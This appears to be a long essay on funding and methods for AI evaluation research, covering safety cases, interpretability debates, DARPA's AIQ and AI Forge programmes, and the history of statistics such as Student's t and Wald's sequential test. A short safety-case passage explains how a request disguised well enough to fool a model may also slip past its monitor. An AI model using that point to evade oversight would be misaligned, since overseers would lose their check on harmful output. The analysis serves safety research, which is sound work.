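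Last, somebody has to rebuild the tests, perhaps by adding new tasks every quarter and reporting scores by date. This is expensive and breaks comparisons with earlier scores. A developer whose headline figure would fall from 85% to 55% has little reason to welcome the change. The funder's categories can also get in the way. In *Should We Abandon the Distinction Between Basic and Applied Research?*, Buck (2022) retells what Narayanamurti and Odumosu found at the Energy Frontier Research Centers, which the US government set up to do basic work on energy. The centers' directors refused to build prototypes because they thought it would no longer count as science, and some energy researchers admitted avoiding the word "device" in their reports. A grant for evaluation theory could have the same effect if it paid for the formula but not for the new benchmark.

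### Safety cases as a shared aim

In 2024 a group of AI safety researchers proposed keeping basic and applied researchers working on the same problem by giving them one practical aim, the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Other industries already use such arguments. Designers of a new American nuclear reactor must show that, in theory, its core would be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. They list the ways an accident could start, estimate how often each would happen, and work out which safety systems would then have to fail for the core to be damaged. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that sequence would damage the core once in 100,000 years.

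The proposal's main claim is that such sums make sense for reactors because nuclear physics supports them, and that AI has no equivalent science. The proposers thought nobody could yet make a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI systems. They wanted researchers to treat the gaps in an imagined future case as a list of basic research questions.

Suppose users make 1,000 attempts a year to get a model's help in breaking into computer networks. The model complies with 2% of them, and a separate monitor misses 5% of the cases in which it complies. The developer would expect 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 undetected success a year. But a request disguised well enough to fool the model may fool the monitor too. If the monitor instead misses half of the cases in which the model complies, the figure is ten. Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure and know a good deal about it. To complete its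 safety argument, the developer needs to answer the general question of how often two AI safeguards fail together, and why.

The proposal uses two ideas from the sociology of science. A trading zone is a place where groups with different methods can cooperate on a local problem without adopting one another's outlook. A boundary object is the thing they cooperate on, which each group may understand in its own way. The proposal's example is the wartime radio transmitter, which physicists saw as an application of electrodynamics and engineers saw as a device with inputs and outputs. A safety case could be a legal requirement to a lawmaker, a list of measurements to a tester, and a source of research questions to a theorist.

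Anyone making a safety case has to state what each test result is supposed to prove, which is useful for evaluation. "The model failed all 500 hacking tasks" supports "the model cannot hack" only if the testers drew out its full ability and the tasks resemble real attacks. Those assumptions are about construct and predictive validity, and writing them down shows where measurement science is missing. But the proposers left the details of their safety cases to later work, so the plan had no results to judge. The flexibility they liked is also a risk, since each group could carry on as before and describe its work as a contribution to the safety case.

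They did expect that some basic research would need to be translated for people working on safety. Work on agent foundations, the abstract theory of goal-directed systems, is about safety but uses language that few testers can follow. Some relevant physics and neuroscience has no obvious connection to safety until someone points it out. *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*, a report on a 2026 workshop, gives an example of this translation. Its speakers wanted to use physics to get statistical guarantees about a model's capabilities and failures, which is the kind of evidence a safety case would need.

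### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, have also been arguing about theory and use. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole mechanisms. The team would instead work directly on safety problems and measure progress on proxy tasks, smaller problems with a checkable result.

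*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends research that takes longer to become useful. In 2022 researchers traced one simple behaviour to more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. According to the essay, newer methods explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A proxy task could easily have failed to measure that progress, because a simpler explanation does not by itself make a model safer.

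*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), treats the debate over interpretability's priorities as the old dispute between basic and applied science. It adopts Stokes's answer, that researchers should start from practical problems and aim to understand deeply the phenomena behind them. It argues that the resulting solutions should generalise and that researchers should know where those solutions will work and where they won't.

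Suppose a detector reads a model's internal activity and correctly flags lies in 95% of ordinary chats. A purely applied team would install it, while a team following the paper's advice would also ask what it responds to. If it responds to a difference between what the model writes and what it represents as true, it should also flag harmless fiction and miss false statements that the model believes. The team can test both predictions, then tell users the situations in which the detector is reliable as well as its score.

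That idea applies easily to evaluation. A tested account of where a benchmark's scores hold would answer the hospital's question about predictive validity far better than a standard error does. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining why a model behaves as it does could be a richer form of evaluation than benchmark accuracy, if we could trust the explanations.

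The main danger is that "use-inspired" work will stop seeking understanding and aim only at use. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes a hybrid approach in which researchers keep the tools of interpretability but judge success by whether a chosen metric improves. By that standard, a detector that raises a score for unknown reasons would count as a success. The ICML paper's standard is stricter because it also requires researchers to state the domain, but a funder would have to enforce that requirement.

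*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, 2026) and *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues) both object that explanations rarely affect what people do. Orgad wants practical outcomes to be a core objective, with criteria to match, but leaves room for exploratory work. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues blame weak foundations. Both positions are compatible with Stokes's scheme, so it is less helpful for dividing a budget than it first appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats the division of resources as an open, nontechnical problem.

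### Disputes about the quadrant itself

In *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy*, the historian David Edgerton argues that no serious analyst believed the linear model that Stokes opposed. Edgerton includes in that model the claim that innovation from basic research is the main source of economic growth. He argues that academics invented the model in the 1980s as a description of the past, and that it is not in Bush's report. Everyone involved knew that the big money went to military and industrial projects. In 1948 Sir Henry Tizard, in effect Britain's chief scientific adviser, said that applying existing knowledge mattered most for industry. Edgerton suspects that the model survives because it makes every new policy look like a break with the past.

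His evidence is good for what British advisers thought and where the money went, but weaker for the United States, where Bush's "pacemaker" statement comes close to meeting everything in Edgerton's definition except the claim about growth. Stokes points to 1957, when Washington responded to the Soviet launch of Sputnik by sharply increasing budgets for almost every branch of science. *The Linear Model of Innovation*, a history of the idea, offers some support to each side, finding that people who used or criticised the model rarely cited a source for it and usually took it for granted.

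Administrators still separate basic from applied research, whatever analysts believed. Buck reproduces a chart from the US National Institutes of Health in which the two always add up to 100%, with no overlap. The energy centres that would not build prototypes were following a similar rule. So Stokes's case can hold without the history. Edgerton's point is still an objection to presenting use-inspired funding as a new idea, since governments had long paid for research aimed at practical problems.

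*RIP* raised a more awkward problem, which is that projects are hard to classify by motive. Narayanamurti and colleagues also object that Stokes kept the words "basic" and "applied". They would replace them with discovery, meaning new knowledge about the world, and invention, meaning knowledge that produces a tool or process for a particular purpose, and trace how each leads to the other over decades. The transistor involved both, and von Klitzing's discovery later depended on what it had made possible. Buck likes the proposal but admits that the new terms sound a lot like the old ones.

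Funders who take the longer view have a further problem, because they cannot observe the next thirty years when an application arrives. Researchers have looked for evidence that is easier to observe than motive. *Translation Readiness Index* (2026) compares the language of papers with that of patented science, and *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) sorts funded education projects by how theoretical or practical they are. Patents would be a poor guide to evaluation research, whose most useful products may be a formula or a better way of sampling. The plan of work is a better guide, because if an applicant promises to check a finding on three tests built by other people, the funder can verify that they did so, whatever their motive.

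Klahr defends Stokes against later writers, who often add arrows to his quadrant diagram pointing towards Pasteur's corner, as if all research should end up there. Fifteen pages after that diagram, Stokes printed a second one, which few people cite, showing how research moves over time. Pure basic and pure applied work can each lead to more of the same or to use-inspired work, which can in turn lead to either. In Klahr's own example, practical problems in running Edison's power networks eventually led to abstract mathematics about the complexity of networks.

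Klahr is right about the diagram, but he presents Stokes as slightly more neutral than he was. In his essay, Stokes wanted a new account of science that would "very much accent the importance" of work in Pasteur's quadrant. The two readings are compatible if this emphasis applies to a neglected part of the budget and not to every scientist's career. An evaluation funder could then pay for some theorems and plenty of ordinary testing, and still ask testers to keep records good enough for others to study.

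Tijssen (2018), in *Anatomy of use-inspired researchers*, objects to the later use of the scheme to classify individual researchers, which large surveys had done for about a decade. The scheme had proved very helpful for discussing institutions and policies. Tijssen's replacement, Pasteur's Cube, has three dimensions and, as Leiden University's *Pasteurs Cube* (2018) describes it, covers research-related activities. Activities are easier to record than motives, and one person may do several kinds in a year. The same evaluator might run a launch test in March and study its failure in June, so a single label for the evaluator would misdescribe one of those activities.

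CSPO's *User Engagement and Scientific Research* says that none of the standard classifications has a place for the people who will use the results and may help shape the research, which is a different omission. The definitions of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that sets standards for research statistics, even excluded activities that actively engage potential users. In AI evaluation, that would leave out a nurse who notices that a model handles tidy notes well but real ones badly.

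## The case for DARPA-style programmes

A nurse may notice that a model handles untidy notes badly, a statistician may know how to study the problem, and the model's developer may have records that would settle the question, but they have little reason to find one another. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, employs programme managers to bring such people together. The managers fund them to reach a stated goal within a few years and can stop the work if it goes badly.

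### How a DARPA programme runs

The Eisenhower administration created DARPA in 1958, a few months after Sputnik. The agency now has six technical offices, and the president requested $5.039 billion for it in fiscal year 2027. It has no laboratories of its own, so universities, companies and government laboratories do the research under contract. Each programme has a manager, usually a scientist or engineer who joins the agency for three to five years. Because their terms are short, managers have to start quickly and can take risks that would worry someone hoping to spend a career there.

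Before a DARPA programme starts, its manager has to answer questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the mid-1970s. What are you trying to do, in plain language? How do people do it today, and where does that fall short? What is new in your approach, and why should it work? Who cares? What are the risks, the cost and the timetable? What midterm and final exams will show whether it has succeeded?

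Suppose a manager proposes a programme to predict, before a hospital buys an AI model, how often the model's discharge summaries will contain a serious error. Hospitals now rely on benchmark scores, which may have little to do with their own notes. The new idea is to estimate the error rate separately for each awkward feature of the notes, such as missing dates, and combine the rates according to how common each feature is on a given ward. Hospitals and insurers care about the answer. The main risk is that errors come from combinations of features that are too rare for their error rates to be estimated. The programme would cost $30 million over three years. For the midterm exam, teams must predict the error rate at one hospital to within two percentage points, and for the final exam they must do the same at five hospitals they have never seen.

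The exams are the hardest part for evaluation research. The manager has to set a numerical target at the start, but the programme exists because there is no good measure.

The contracts then run in phases, each ending in an exam. A separate organisation usually runs the exam so that researchers don't assess their own work, as NIST did for DARPA's speech and text programmes from the 1980s onwards. Suppose six teams on the hospital programme get $2 million each for the first phase, and two of them miss the midterm target badly without a convincing explanation. The manager can end their contracts and divide the next phase's $12 million among the other four, at $3 million each. Ordinary research grants rarely work this way, because the funder chooses a project once and then waits for the final report.

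### Where the model should work

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, say the DARPA model needs flexible administration and programme directors with real authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively. They judge that it best suits mission-oriented research on a technology at the start of its S-curve, within an inefficient innovation system. The best source for measured outcomes is the research on a sister agency's energy awards.

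A mission gives the programme manager a customer and a way to recognise success. AI evaluation has many customers, such as a defence department deciding whether to field a system or a hospital deciding whether to buy one. They want to know how often the system will fail in use. This is a question of predictive validity, and a manager can test whether researchers have answered it. Construct validity suits such a programme less well because nobody has to define "reasoning" by a deadline, although a confused definition may make the customer's forecast less accurate.

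The S-curve describes how a technology's performance tends to grow with effort, slowly at first, then steeply, then hardly at all. Early on, a modest programme can make a large difference. AI evaluation shows some signs of being at that stage, since researchers are still introducing basic statistical practices. But at that stage nobody can tell whether rapid growth will follow. Srivastava's theorem showed that random tests alone cannot guarantee against triggers that are rare in testing but common in deployment, so a programme that promises guarantees needs information from other sources. Models also improve quickly, so a method developed on one generation of chatbots may work poorly on the next.

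Evaluation research fits the third condition best. As Nelson argued, no single developer will pay for a result that helps every developer, and developers keep many of their test results to themselves. Theorists and testers get little credit for doing each other's work, such as checking a theorem on forty models or proving one, but DARPA can pay them to do it. DARPA can't easily make companies open their records, so a programme that brings theorists and testers together may still have to rely on publicly available models.

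### Artificial Intelligence Quantified

DARPA's main programme on these questions is Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), announced in 2024. DARPA (2024) summed up the view of the programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, as "it all boils down to math". On the programme's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, DARPA compares current AI tests to quizzes for people and says there is no reason to expect the same answers after even a simple rewording of the questions.

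DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), turned this view into a hypothesis that the programme could disprove. The hypothesis is that mathematical methods, together with better measurement and modelling, will make it possible to guarantee what an AI system can do. DARPA asked for two kinds of team. Theory teams, led for example by mathematicians, statisticians or theoretical computer scientists, derive results about when a model's performance on one set of problems carries over to others. Testing teams of computational, cognitive or behavioural scientists check those results at scale. No organisation may do both kinds of work.

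The rule gives theorists some of the protection that the Bowman committee wanted, since a theory team has its own contract and no launch tests to run. Theorists must still deliver software that works with the testers' system, along with a schedule, the assumptions behind their predictions and a plan for working together. Every contract also includes terms for sharing information, so the teams should at least be able to see each other's work, like the helpers in Polanyi's jigsaw example.

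The call divides the work into three levels of problem. At the specific-problem level, a team predicts a model's results on particular questions. DARPA suggested hiding some questions from an existing benchmark and using the rest to predict the model's results on them. The prediction should fall within 5% of the test value, a target DARPA stated only for this level.

The difficulty of predicting a model's score to within 5% of its value depends on the score. If a model gets 80% on a large set of hidden questions, the margin is four percentage points, so any prediction from 76% to 84% meets the target. Testing the model on a random sample of 400 questions gets that close about 95% of the time. If the model gets 20%, the margin is one point, and random sampling needs about 6,400 questions to be as reliable. Meeting the target is therefore impressive only if a team does it with few questions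 or on tasks where the model scores low.

One method DARPA suggested uses Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. Suppose a mathematician could show that a model's chance of success never changes by more than 0.2 for each unit of distance between two questions, on some measure of how different they are. If the model succeeds 90% of the time on one question, we would know without testing that it succeeds at least 85% of the time on a rewording 0.25 units away, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. It is hard to find a measure of distance for which the limit is both true and small.

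The next level covers classes of problems, such as all those that require a certain skill, and how classes combine. If a model gets 90% on arithmetic and 80% on reading tables, its success rate on questions that need both could be between 70% and 80%, even if each skill works as well in combination as it does alone. The rate would be 80% if the model failed at arithmetic only where it also misread the table, 72% if the two failures were independent, and 70% if they never coincided. A theory of composition would have to predict the actual rate.

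At the level of natural classes, DARPA reversed the question. Given a class of problems such as logical reasoning, the team must predict which model will do best, ideally from the models' designs. A team guessing at random between two models would pick the better one for at least 15 of 20 classes only about one time in fifty.

The programme has two 18-month phases. The first covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and model architectures. DARPA planned meetings about six and twelve months after the start, site visits, monthly calls with each team, and an evaluation at the end of each phase. The testers were to use Llama and at least one other open model from a list that included phi-2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They were to retrain the models slightly, in effect turning public models into private ones.

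### Testing a theorem

The software company Kitware leads the testing. According to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Kitware has a $3.7 million contract and plans to check the theory teams' predictions on large datasets and current full-scale models. *MAGNET*, a paper written while Kitware's toolkit of the same name was still a prototype, explains how the toolkit differs from a benchmark. The tester writes a theoretical claim and its assumptions on an "evaluation card", and the software runs experiments to confirm or refute the claim.

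A card might include the claim that a model's accuracy on algebra questions will fall by no more than three points when someone rewords them, assuming the rewording keeps the same numbers. If accuracy falls by ten points, either the theorem behind the claim has an error or the real model breaks one of its assumptions. A claim can also pass the test but be useless. "Accuracy will be between 10% and 100%" will nearly always be true, so testers have to check how narrow a guarantee is as well as whether it holds.

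DARPA told bidders to plan for a start on 15 January 2025, which would have ended the eighteen-month first phase in July 2026. At least one team started later. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records an award to SRI International, a Californian research institute, dated 15 May 2025. Eighteen months from that date would end in mid-November 2026.

In July 2026 Shafto reviewed the programme's first year at *Combining Theory and Benchmarks*, an ICML workshop in Seoul. The workshop was motivated by the complaint that benchmarks measure performance without guaranteeing when a capability will appear. Shafto's abstract for the workshop mentions "promising avenues forward" but contains no figures. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) describes the talk and the testing method but also gives no score against the 5% target.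 Neither account therefore shows whether the theory teams' predictions were accurate enough, which a funder considering copying AIQ would want to know first.

### Predicting a benchmark from eight questions

The AIQ-funded paper *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a model's full benchmark score from a handful of answers. The method is useful because running every model on every benchmark is too expensive. In one collection of 133 benchmarks, only 23% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a reported score.

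The method reuses answers from earlier evaluations, and it can compare two models even when they answered different questions. Suppose one model has answered "What is 15% of 80?" and another has answered "What is 20% of 60?" Earlier methods of this kind would discard this pair, because they compared models only on questions that both had answered. Helm and colleagues turn each question and each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the two models' answers, giving more weight to pairs of answers whose questions are alike. Doing this for every pair of models gives a table of the distances between them. A standard technique converts the table into an eight-dimensional map, in which models that answer alike lie close together.

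To predict a new model's score on a task, the method finds the five models nearest to it on the map and averages their scores. If they scored 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.80, the estimate is 0.75. The researchers then blend this with the ordinary estimate from the new model's own answers. If the new model answered five of eight questions correctly, its ordinary estimate is 0.625, and weighting the two equally gives about 0.69. The method chooses the actual weights from the data.

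Helm and colleagues tried this on two collections of results, one with 93 models and 18 tasks and the other with 45 models and 16 tasks. For each prediction they left out every other model from the same developer, so that the method could not copy the score of a closely related model. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | 93 models, 1 question per task | 93 models, 8 questions | 45 models, 1 question | 45 models, 8 questions |
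|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.292 | 0.092 | 0.224 | 0.081 |
| Neighbours alone | 0.137 | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Blend of the two | 0.126 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.050 |

With eight questions per task, the blend's average error was 0.073 on the larger collection and 0.050 on the smaller one, against 0.092 and 0.081 for plain sampling. The error of plain sampling shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so it would need about 13 and 21 questions respectively to do as well. Saving five to thirteen questions matters little for a multiple-choice test, but it is valuable when each question is a long task for an AI agent. At eight questions, the neighbours alone did worse than plain sampling on the larger collection. Similar models aren't identical, and asking the new model more questions doesn't reduce the difference.

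These figures come from the researchers' own experiments, not the programme's test. The researchers chose the data and used far fewer questions than a tester normally would, so the errors can't be compared with the 5% target. They also hid results at random, but Helm and colleagues acknowledge that real gaps are not random, because who made a model, when it came out and how well people expect it to do all affect which tests it takes. The method also predicts only the rest of a benchmark, so it would make testing cheaper but would not tell the hospital how well a model performs on the ward.

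It is also hard to say how much credit AIQ deserves. The idea came out of discussions in the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers interested in evaluation, and members of the team had been publishing on ways to compare models by their answers since at least 2023.

### AI Forge

DARPA has since set up a second programme with much shorter projects, announced on 1 June in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). DARPA and NSF developed the programme jointly, working with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NSF expected the programme's forum of universities, companies and government bodies to begin that summer. A nonprofit administers the forum for DARPA.

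The programme's guide, DARPA's *AI Forge*, lists 15 research challenges, five each in interpretability, control of AI systems, and robustness against attack. The sponsors drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and plan to revise the list every six months. Three challenges directly concern evaluation: developing tests that credibly predict an AI agent's performance, trustworthy measures of robustness, and ways to judge AI systems that do science better than the experts checking them.

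GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes how universities get awards. A university submits one short proposal on one challenge, and a governing council chooses which teams will present at a pitch day. The council selects the winners after the pitches, and they have 12 months to do the work and then demonstrate their results to the council. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including overheads. DARPA's guide promises researchers access to the most advanced models and to large amounts of computing power, which many university teams lack. The published steps do not include a separate testing team like AIQ's, so the council's judgement of the demonstration has to take the place of separate testing.

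### Deadlines and theory

Even AIQ's three years are short for mathematical research, which may find a use in AI testing only decades later. Aiyer and colleagues' 2026 results on which metrics an evaluator can measure rest partly on a theorem from 1985. The technique that turns Helm and colleagues' table of distances into a map goes back to a 1952 paper by the psychologist Warren Torgerson. No programme manager could have set interim goals for the theorem or for Torgerson's paper with AI testing in mind.

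Directed programmes can still produce theory. AIQ funded a new theorem as well as a new method. Helm and colleagues prove that, given enough earlier models to learn from, their method should do no worse than the version that needs shared questions. But a programme can move quickly partly because someone else funded the older mathematics it uses. If every funder of evaluation research worked in 36-month phases, the supply of such mathematics would eventually run low, and the loss would be hard to notice for a decade or more.

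Some features of AIQ reduce the problem. DARPA allowed theory teams to study the limits of generalisation as well as when it is possible, so a proof that a certain prediction is impossible could count as progress. Programmes can also shorten the slower stages between an idea and its use. Shafto's talk in Seoul included work that uses AI to translate theories into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. That could save months of checking, although a checked proof may still rest on assumptions that don't hold for real models.

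A 12-month award is a harder case. AI Forge requires a project's leader to spend at least 20% of their time on it, or about one day a week. A team with a promising result could use the money to try it on larger models, but a team starting from a question would probably have to choose one it could answer by the demonstration. New rounds every six months let researchers apply again, but applying takes time, and a mathematician who needs five years would have to win several awards in a row.

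### Targets that settle the question too early

The more serious objection for evaluation research is that setting a numerical target means deciding what counts as a good measurement before the work begins. On the programming benchmark described earlier, a model scored 85% overall but only 55% on tasks it had not seen in training. If a tester hides 80 of the 400 tasks at random, the model will already have seen about 60 of them. A team that predicts 85% for the hidden tasks will be almost exactly right and will pass the kind of exam that AIQ set for specific problems, but the buyer will still have a model that scores 55% on new tasks.

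DARPA has used targets of this kind for AI agents as well. It asked small businesses for a simulated marketplace in which to test agents, and wanted a demonstration by month 12 with "allocative efficiencies of >90%". Allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. If a seller would accept $40 for something that a buyer values at $100, any sale between those prices produces the full gain of $60. A sale at $99 is therefore perfectly efficient, although the buyer's agent has gained only $1 for its owner. The target would be a reasonable check that the marketplace works, but someone deciding whether to trust an agent with their shopping would need a different one.

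AIQ has some defences. Predictions about whole classes of problems are harder to get right by accident, and Kitware plans to generate difficult problems from outside the original domain, which could expose a model that has memorised its benchmark. But testers have to suspect a source of error before they can test for it, even when the check, such as sorting tasks by publication date, seems obvious afterwards.

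Having no target is worse in some ways, because a theorist whose prediction fails can usually find a reason to change the question. A separate tester with a fixed rule makes that harder. The manager can change the test if it turns out to measure the wrong thing. Whether they do depends on the person, and a manager who has promised the director predictions within 5% has a reason not to. A funder could make the change easier by paying the testers to review the measure at the end of each phase and propose a new one, with the results under both measures open to everyone in the programme.

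## Where earlier measurement science came from

Supporters of separate theory, use-inspired research and directed programmes all appeal to history, but most of their examples concern engines, microbes and bombs. The history of methods for judging measurements is closer to the problem of AI evaluation. If Stokes was right, many of these methods should have started with a practical need. Checking this means asking, in each case, who paid, what problem was pressing, what existing theory the researchers used, and what general result followed.

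### Small samples at the Guinness brewery

W. S. Gosset, a trained chemist, joined Guinness in Dublin in 1899. Brewing experiments came in short series, with variable materials and changing temperatures, but the statistical methods of the day assumed long series. The usual method treated the standard deviation of a sample as the true one. This causes little error with 1,000 measurements, but with four, the sample's standard deviation may be badly wrong.

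Suppose a brewer grows two barleys side by side on four pairs of plots, and the first yields more by 2, 4, 6 and 8 units. The average advantage is 5 units and its standard error about 1.3. The old method gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 7.5, while Gosset's gives 0.9 to 9.1. The brewer should still prefer the first barley, but be much less sure how much better it is.

Gosset's idea was to measure the distance between the sample's average and the true average in units of the sample's own standard deviation. In modern notation,

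*t* = √*n* (*x̄* − μ)/*s*

where *n* is the number of measurements, *x̄* their average, *s* their standard deviation and μ the true average. The unknown true standard deviation cancels out, so the distribution of *t* depends only on *n*. One table therefore serves for barley, hours of sleep or anything else that roughly follows the normal curve. In *The Probable Error of a Mean*, which Gosset published in 1908 under the pseudonym Student, he worked out a case with ten measurements. The normal curve gave odds of about 7,000 to 1 where the real odds were about 550 to 1, so it understated the chance of being wrong about thirteenfold.

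The Guinness brewery supplied Gosset's question. It "forced him to confront problems of small sample statistics", as Box (1987) writes in *Guinness, Gosset, Fisher, and Small Samples*. Guinness also gave technical staff leave to study, according to Zabell (2008) in *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"*. Gosset spent two terms of 1906–07 in the London laboratory of the statistician Karl Pearson. Guinness had a rule against its chemists publishing, but relaxed it after Gosset pleaded that his mathematics would be of no use to rival brewers.

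Much of the mathematics already existed. Friedrich Robert Helmert, a German specialist in measuring the Earth, derived the distribution of the sample variance in 1876. Jakob Lüroth reached the *t*-distribution by a different route that same year, as did Francis Edgeworth in 1883. Gosset knew none of this, so he guessed the variance result from a pattern in his algebra and left a gap in the proof. R. A. Fisher, then a young Cambridge mathematician, sent him a complete proof in 1912. Hardly anyone outside Guinness used the method until the 1920s, when Fisher extended it to comparisons of two averages and to regression.

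Both sides can cite this history. Helmert's work shows that theorists could derive most of the result without a brewery's problems to solve, but also that what they derived could go unused for thirty years. His work also had a practical side, since he followed Gauss in studying the errors of real measurements.

### Wald and the wasted shells

The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that Bush directed, funded one of the best counterexamples to the linear model, the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. The group's members included Milton Friedman and the mathematician Abraham Wald. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, the mathematician Warren Weaver began recruiting the group in 1942 after military officers asked for simpler versions of some papers on air combat.

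Tests of new ordnance could require thousands of rounds. An officer told W. Allen Wallis, the group's director, that an experienced observer could often see after a few hundred that a new design was far better or far worse than hoped. According to Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), an economics blog's account based on Wallis's memoir, Wallis and Friedman made some progress on a rule for stopping early, decided that the mathematics might be beyond them, and took the idea to Wald. Wald was unenthusiastic, but two days later he telephoned to say that tests that allowed early stopping existed, that they were more powerful than the standard ones, and that he could explain how to construct them.

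Wald's rule compares two hypotheses after every observation. Suppose a batch of shells is good if 10% are duds and bad if 30% are, and the tester allows a 5% chance of error either way. After each round, the tester calculates how probable the results so far would be with a bad batch and divides that by how probable they would be with a good one. The tester rejects the batch if this ratio rises above 0.95/0.05 = 19, accepts it if the ratio falls below 1/19, and otherwise keeps testing. Each dud multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each sound shell multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the first three shells are duds, the ratio reaches 27 and the tester rejects the batch. If the first twelve are sound, it falls to about 0.049, just below the lower limit, and the tester accepts the batch.

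Wald's approximate formulas give an average of about 23 shells for a good batch and 17 for a bad one. A fixed-size test would need 41 shells to keep both error rates under 5%, so Wald's rule saves about 44% of the shells on a good batch and 58% on a bad one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* gives the average saving as 50% or more in many cases. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

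The reasoning behind the rule applies beyond shells, for example to a factory inspecting batches or a doctor comparing two drugs, as Peter Armitage explains in an encyclopedia article, *Sequential Analysis*. But the results have to arrive quickly enough to guide the next decision, so the method would not suit a social policy whose effects take five years to appear. Armitage also thought that postwar theory had perhaps got ahead of its practical applications.

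Wald built on earlier work. In 1929 Harold Dodge and Harry Romig had published inspection schemes that took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive, and the probability ratio was already central to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of hypothesis testing. Wald himself had published a general theory of statistical decisions in 1939, shortly after a Carnegie fellowship helped bring him to Columbia. The International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008) calls his work on decisions probably his most important contribution to mathematical statistics, describes his interest in specialised applications as casual, and says the war interrupted the decision theory for a long time. Urgent work thus produced one general result and delayed another, much as the Bowman committee would have predicted.

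### Radar operators and signal detection

A radar operator sees a faint mark on a screen and has to decide whether it is an aircraft or noise. A nervous operator reports nearly every mark, and so misses few aircraft but raises many false alarms. To compare two operators, a tester has to measure how well each can tell aircraft from noise separately from how readily each reports a mark.

Signal detection theory does this. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates it with a memory test in which people see a mixture of old and new faces. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old, which makes 84% of the answers correct. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but calls half the new ones old, and gets 74% correct. The first seems to have the better memory. The theory instead assumes that each face produces a memory signal of varying strength,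 that old faces produce stronger signals on average, and that each person says "old" when the signal passes a personal threshold. If both kinds of signal follow normal curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of the curve. The first person scores 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2.0, and the second 2.05 − 0, or about 2.05. Their memories are about equally good, and the difference in accuracy comes from the second person's willingness to say "old". The same calculation applies to a medical scan or to a monitor that flags harmful AI output, which is why a result that began with radar now has so many uses.

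According to Acoustics Today (2021), signal detection theory originated in the 1950s in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, a group funded by the US Army Signal Corps. Two members, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall, wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors, and Wilson Tanner applied the ideas to human perception. The theory followed wartime radar research, including the work that Lawson and Uhlenbeck collected in *Threshold Signals* (1950), a volume on receiving faint signals.

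The other half of signal detection theory came from statistics. In *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, Swets, Branneman and colleagues described the theory as "modeled after statistical-decision theory", the field Wald had been working in before the war. The idea that perception is a noisy measurement was older. Gustav Fechner had applied Gauss's theory of errors to human judgement in 1860, but according to *Rediscovering the Past* (1994), his theory vanished despite strong results.

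### Separating ability from difficulty

A pupil who answers 60% of an easy test correctly may know less than one who answers 40% of a hard one. Item response theory, which evaluators have since applied to AI models, accounts for this by placing each person's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed one version in the 1950s while working on reading tests for pupils who had received remedial teaching and on intelligence tests for the army. In the United States, Frederic Lord developed another at the Educational Testing Service, which sells examinations and needs to compare candidates who sat different ones.

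In Rasch's model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

*P* = e^(θ − *b*) / (1 + e^(θ − *b*))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The model's most important property is that ability cancels out when we compare two questions using only the people who answered exactly one of them correctly. The odds that it was the first question are e^(θ − *b*₁) / e^(θ − *b*₂), which simplifies to e^(*b*₂ − *b*₁). If the second question is one unit harder, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 for weak and strong pupils alike. A tester can therefore compare questions without a representative sample of pupils and, by a similar argument, compare pupils who answered different questions, neither of which is possible with an ordinary percentage score.

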